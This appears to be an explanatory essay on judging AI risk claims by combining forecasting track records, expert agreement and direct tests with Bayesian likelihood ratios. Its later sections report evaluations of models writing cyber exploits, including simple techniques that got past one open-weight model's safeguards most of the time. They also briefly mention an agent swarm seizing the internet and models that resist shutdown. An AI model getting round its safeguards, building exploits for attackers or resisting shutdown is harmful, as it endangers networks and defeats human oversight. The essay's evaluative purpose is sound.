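Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters missed by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns and conclude that the experts' view of AI progress fits the facts about 65 times as well as the superforecasters' view. But all four depend on the same rapid improvement in language models. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the formula for the effective number of sources reduces the 65 to about 3.4. That still favours the experts, but not by enough to rely on them for everything.

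Forecasts on other subjects are another reason for caution. The experts expected carbon-free hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. Experts may simply expect faster progress in whatever they study, which helped them on AI and hurt them on green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

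Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

### LEAP's first results and its 2026 update

LEAP has had less time to collect results, but several of its forecasts are already out of date:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030; public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
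| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because it comes from only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that earlier models had solved three of these between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set the new record by solving five, so it added two to the number of problems that any AI model had solved.

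Experts more clearly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance was the same each year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Technical staff at AI companies did not share the forecasts of their bosses, who predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

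The panel has since moved slowly toward expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

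On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. They expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, whereas the experts say 2030. If most of the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expects this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. So someone who learned from the tournament that superforecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress, and adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts upward relative to the experts', might now be correcting a mistake the superforecasters no longer make.

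### Todd's score for each group

The broadest comparison so far comes from Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP himself, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

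Revenue, like benchmark performance, grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. But the companies' own projections were sometimes too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

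The independent forecasters who predicted the fastest progress also did fairly well. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI largely automates AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, something they expected to take a year would take 16 months.

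Todd has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. But he also reports forecasts he got wrong, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less favorable picture. As of September 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions about AI and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Some of the disagreement with Todd comes from scoring, since the ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly a success. The ledger also covers the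 most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The recent underestimates may reflect an unusually fast period rather than a lasting bias.

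### How much to discount what companies say

Company leaders were closer than superforecasters to the truth about how fast AI was improving, even though the leaders had a motive to exaggerate. Their predictions of human-level AI help to justify enormous investments, and Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that many researchers saw these predictions as marketing spin.

The record supports discounting a leader's date more than the direction of the claim. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within six to twelve months. Todd's rule would widen that range to six to 36 months, or March 2027 to September 2029. This corrects only for how soon AI systems might have the necessary skills. It doesn't address Ciaran Martin's objection that Amodei never explained how the botnet would survive.

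It also makes sense to discount forecasts by role instead of by sector. The leaders' forecasts were much more aggressive than those of technical staff in LEAP, so industry has no single track record to judge. Government has hardly any record, because LEAP has no separate group of officials and Todd doesn't score them. Anyone deciding how far to trust a ministry's AI forecasts will have to look for its old ones and check them against what happened.

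### From capabilities to harms

Someone who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do may still be wrong about the damage it will cause. In its review of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks. With only 38 answers, the review might have missed a weak link, but the result doesn't support claims that better forecasters are either more or less worried about these risks.

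A separate survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 supports this. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI reports that the respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. But respondents who expected AI better than humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

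The forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "High" in 2025, which it did. OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, so even this prediction was not a forecast of harm.

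Forecasters can also err in both directions on a single risk claim. They expected AI to progress more slowly on the virology test than it did, then overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. Revising every forecast upwards after the first result would have made the second error worse. Todd gives an economic example in which he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. He judges that they were right, even though AI improved much faster than they expected.

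More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including several on AI's economic effects, and those will better test who understands AI's consequences. Before then, people may also be able to consult AI systems, which now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the news. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how quickly that skill declines as questions become less ordinary, and questions about human extinction are very different from ordinary ones.

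## Combining agreement with other evidence into a judgement

Track records, endorsements and laboratory trials are different kinds of evidence, but each has a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule can combine them into one rough probability. The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down the claim, with a size and a date, and the most reasonable alternative to it.
2. Choose starting odds before looking at who endorses the claim.
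3. Ask people in each sector, and record "no", "don't know" and "haven't seen the evidence" separately.
4. Trace every answer to its origin, and merge the answers that share one.
5. Give each remaining answer a likelihood ratio, allowing for what the speaker gains by it.
6. Add any direct tests, and take out the opinions that rest on them.
7. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios, then see how far the result moves when the inputs change.
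8. Report the result with its dissenters and a review date, and decide separately what to do about it.

The first step includes an alternative because a likelihood ratio always compares two statements, and a careless choice of alternative can inflate the ratio. In its guideline on reporting the strength of evidence in court, the European network of forensic institutes, ENFSI (2015), warns that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" might produce the largest ratio against a suspect. Similarly, a working exploit written by an AI model is overwhelming evidence if the alternative is that models can't program, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is that they do no better than the tools attackers already have.

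### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the claim is that AI callers can now talk bank staff into resetting a customer's password at least twice as often as human fraudsters can. Before hearing from any sector, a reader gives this odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. All four sectors then endorse it:

| Sector | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
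| Academics | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Government | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Independents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The labs get the lowest ratio because they would often make the claim anyway, perhaps for the publicity. The probability then changes as the reader learns more:

| What the reader knows | Ratios multiplied | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors endorse the claim | 1.33 × 2.5 × 2 × 2 | 13.3 | 77% |
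| The government relied on lab data | 2 × 2.5 × 2 | 10 | 71% |
| A direct test supports the claim | 2 × 2.5 × 2 × 5 | 50 | 93% |
| The labs and the government both relied on that test | 2.5 × 2 × 5 | 25 | 86% |

The reader reached 77% by treating the four endorsements as independent. When the reader learns that officials formed their view by analysing the labs' data, they have to use one ratio for the labs and the government together, because using both would count the same data twice. They choose the government's ratio of 2, assuming that officials would have rejected poor data more readily than the labs. If the officials had only repeated the labs' conclusion, the reader would use the labs' ratio of 1.33 for the pair, and the probability would be about 63%.

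The reader then finds a trial in which a bank had AI callers and professional testers ring its own staff. Its result is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the probability to 93%. But the reader later learns that the bank had given its results to the labs, and that the officials had analysed the same data. The calculation already includes the trial, so the reader has to remove the factor of 2 for people who had read about it. This lowers the probability from 93% to 86% and nearly doubles the chance that the claim is false, from 7% to 14%.

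The academics and independents need the same check. If they had also only read about the trial, only the ratio of 5 would remain, and the probability would be 56%.

### Which input matters most

The inputs are guesses, so the reader should try other plausible values. Starting from the final 86% and changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
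| Starting probability (20%) | 5% | 57% | 50% | 96% |
| Ratio for the direct test (5) | 2 | 71% | 10 | 93% |
| Ratio for the academics (2.5) | 1.5 | 79% | 4 | 91% |

The starting probability matters most here. Doubling the starting odds has the same effect as doubling any of the ratios, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of plausible values. In this table the starting odds vary by a factor of 19, the test's ratio by a factor of 5 and the academics' ratio by less than 3. A reader who began at 1% would reach only 20% on the same evidence.

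Reporting the combined ratio, 25, as well as the final probability therefore helps readers with different starting odds calculate their own probability. Forensic scientists divide the work in a similar way. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), the scientist reports the strength of the findings and leaves the starting odds to the court.

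### Where the ratios come from

An agency's track record is the best guide to how much weight its endorsement deserves. Suppose an agency endorsed eight of the ten past claims that came true and four of the ten that didn't. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. But if one answer in each group had been different, the ratio could have been 1.4 or 3. And few agencies have made even 20 predictions about AI that anyone can score.

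Some existing predictions are too easy to be informative. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in an earlier assessment that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. The agency defines its probability words, which helps with scoring, but even a small increase would have made the forecast correct.

When there is no track record, the ratio must come from judgement. ENFSI allows this if the expert can show the experience behind it, and wants the probabilities as numbers because words like "rare" are undefined. It also recommends writing down the probabilities for each possible finding before the examination. Someone canvassing experts can similarly decide how much weight to give an endorsement from each sector before asking for any.

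Borrowing an expert's ratio is risky because, as *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) argues, the listener also accepts all the background beliefs and modelling assumptions behind it. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) adds that if two experts give different ratios for the same evidence, a listener can't adopt both. The listener has to treat the experts' statements as new evidence and form their own ratio. This makes the procedure more subjective than its arithmetic suggests, but a reader can at least see each guess and change it.

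### Numbers or words

Some people would rather report a verbal grade, such as "moderate support", than a number. Marquis and colleagues argue that a number can suggest a precise calculation when the judgement rests only on experience, and that people generally prefer to receive uncertain information in words. They add that a phrase like "the results support this explanation rather than that one" keeps attention on the strength of the evidence.

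Their main argument against grades is that nobody can multiply "moderate" by "weak", so a grade can't be combined with other evidence. Readers also understand the words differently. ENFSI calls a ratio of 2 to 10 "weak support" and warns that people may take this to favour the other side. On its scale, the example's total of 25 is "moderate support", which sounds weaker than 86%. Both descriptions are correct, because the grade describes only the evidence, while the percentage also depends on the starting odds.

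Organizations also use different words for the final probability. US intelligence agencies, following ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), would call 86% "very likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would call it "likely", because its "very likely" starts at 90%.

The climate panel also has a grading system that suits this subject better. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask writers to grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, the agreement as low, medium or high. A single grade would hide the difference between a claim with high agreement but limited evidence and one with high agreement and robust evidence. A range of probabilities together with these two grades is probably the most honest summary of an AI risk claim.

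### Two contrasting claims

The claim that current models help skilled attackers write exploits is fairly likely even before considering any tests, since better software tools have generally helped skilled attackers. The tests of Claude Mythos Preview made it more likely, and later tests by other organisations have added to the evidence.

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos beat in April, and nobody had planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which shows that the test could give a negative result. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

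The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, makes that limitation less reassuring. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used the model to attack six recent releases of Firefox. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and the computing cost about $1,000. Anthropic staff also found the model good at building exploits. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison with Claude should carry somewhat less weight. Its finding about exploits needs less of a discount because it fits Epoch AI's results.

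Academics also contributed to this evidence. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark on which Anthropic tested Mythos, its academic authors developed the design and method.

However, agreement from another organisation does not always add independent evidence. The NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the institute's result. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called this result a significant step up. The institute had also consulted the NCSC when building its harder networks. The two British bodies should therefore count as one source for this claim.

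The claim that AI will kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 has no close precedent, so people start from very different odds, and no test can produce the outcome on a small scale. Experts in every sector would probably hear the same arguments today whether or not such a catastrophe is coming, so their endorsements have likelihood ratios close to 1.

Hardly any group endorses the claim as stated. LEAP's median expert gave a catastrophe of this size a 1% to 5% chance of happening by 2050, depending on how fast AI progresses. Many experts agree that the risk deserves attention, but they can agree on that without thinking the claim is probably true. Someone who puts the probability at 1% can say the risk deserves attention, and so can someone who puts it at 60%.

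Agreement is stronger evidence for the exploit claim than for the catastrophe claim because the people who agree could have found out that they were wrong, and several of them investigated separately. A reader who has no time to study the tests can use this agreement as a good substitute, but it adds little once the reader has taken the tests into account. The catastrophe claim has almost no evidence besides opinion, so a reader can easily give agreement too much weight. Tests of the steps that might lead to catastrophe, such as whether people can shut down a model that resists, would be more informative than another survey.

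### How to report the result

A good report lets a stranger see how the writer reached the judgement and what would overturn it. ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and name developments that would change their minds. They also have to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. For the exploit claim, a short report might look like this:

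| Item | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | AI models available now let skilled attackers write working exploits faster or more cheaply than earlier tools did |
| Alternative | Checking and repairing the models' work takes as long as they save |
| Who was asked | No survey; published tests and statements from all four sectors |
| Separate origins | At least three: the AI Security Institute, Epoch AI and Anthropic, the last two partly testing the same model |
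| Who dissents, and why | Few dispute the capability; some security practitioners doubt that it will greatly increase harm |
| Probability | About 95%, a judgement |
| Evidence and agreement | Robust evidence on what models do alone, limited evidence on how much they help people; high agreement |
| What would change it | A controlled trial in which skilled attackers gained no time or money from a model |
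| Review date | 5 March 2027, or earlier if such a trial appears |

The date of a judgement matters because the evidence can change within weeks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed this rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The two reports may be compatible, since attackers could be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. But anyone who wrote "no sign of use by attackers" on 3 November needed to revise it by the end of the month.

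The later article also shows why the exact claim has to say "faster or more cheaply". The NCSC said the attackers' AI tools gave them no new capability and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but it thought the tools increased the speed and scale of attacks and reduced their cost. If the claim omitted that phrase, a reader could cite the NCSC for or against it.

### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in this procedure leave visible signs:

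| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting one source twice | Two endorsements cite the same test or repeat the same unusual figure |
| Treating the ratio as the odds of the claim | The report never mentions starting odds |
| Using evidence for one step to support another | The sources tested models, but the conclusion is about deaths or losses |
| Choosing ratios to get the desired answer | Nobody wrote them down before seeing the endorsements |
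| Leaving out unwelcome results | The list contains no failed tests, refusals or dissenters |
| Giving 50% to mean "we don't know" | No reason appears for choosing 50% over 5% or 95% |
| Stating confidence without explaining it | "High confidence" appears with no probability and no account of the evidence |

Lawyers call the second mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), explains that findings can be more probable under one account than under another without that account being the more likely one. In the bank example, someone who mistook a total ratio of 10 for odds of 10 to 1 would report 91% instead of the correct 71%.

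ENFSI gives a good example of evidence for one step being used in place of evidence for another. A suspect in an assault has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from innocent contact. An examiner who can't judge how the DNA got there may be tempted to report only a likelihood ratio for whose it is. That ratio would be enormous, but nobody disputes whose DNA it is, and a jury could mistake the number for proof of the assault. A writer who has no data on harm and reports a model's benchmark score instead makes the same mistake as the examiner.

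Stating confidence without explaining it has caused trouble before. According to the US National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that did this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse how likely an event is with how good the evidence is.

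### Credibility and the decision to act

How probable a claim is and whether to act on it are separate questions. The simplest rule is that a precaution is worth buying if

**probability of the harm × share of the harm it prevents × size of the harm > cost of the precaution**

Suppose a power company could spend $2 million on backup controls that would halve the damage from an AI-run attack, which would otherwise cost $1 billion. The controls are worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 0.4%. A manager who puts it at 2% thinks the attack probably won't happen but should still buy them. The bank in the earlier example might find the claim about AI callers 86% likely and still do nothing, if it expected to lose $50,000 and the remedy cost $200,000.

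Medical guideline writers make a similar distinction. The widely used GRADE system, described in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, rates both the quality of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation. Poor evidence usually leads to a weak recommendation, but MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five kinds of exception, such as a treatment that may save lives in a life-threatening situation. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

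That test suits grave AI risks with weak evidence. Testing models before release costs relatively little, and governments could stop requiring it if the danger proved imaginary. A permanent ban on advanced AI would cost far more in that case, so a more credible claim is needed to justify it. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise ask climate scientists to report improbable but severe outcomes, because decision-makers need to know about them.

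The rule also needs an estimate of how well the precaution works, which is often as uncertain as the risk. For example, the Delphi study's experts expected a drop from 21% to 12% from practical precautions against AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, but that estimate is also only an opinion.
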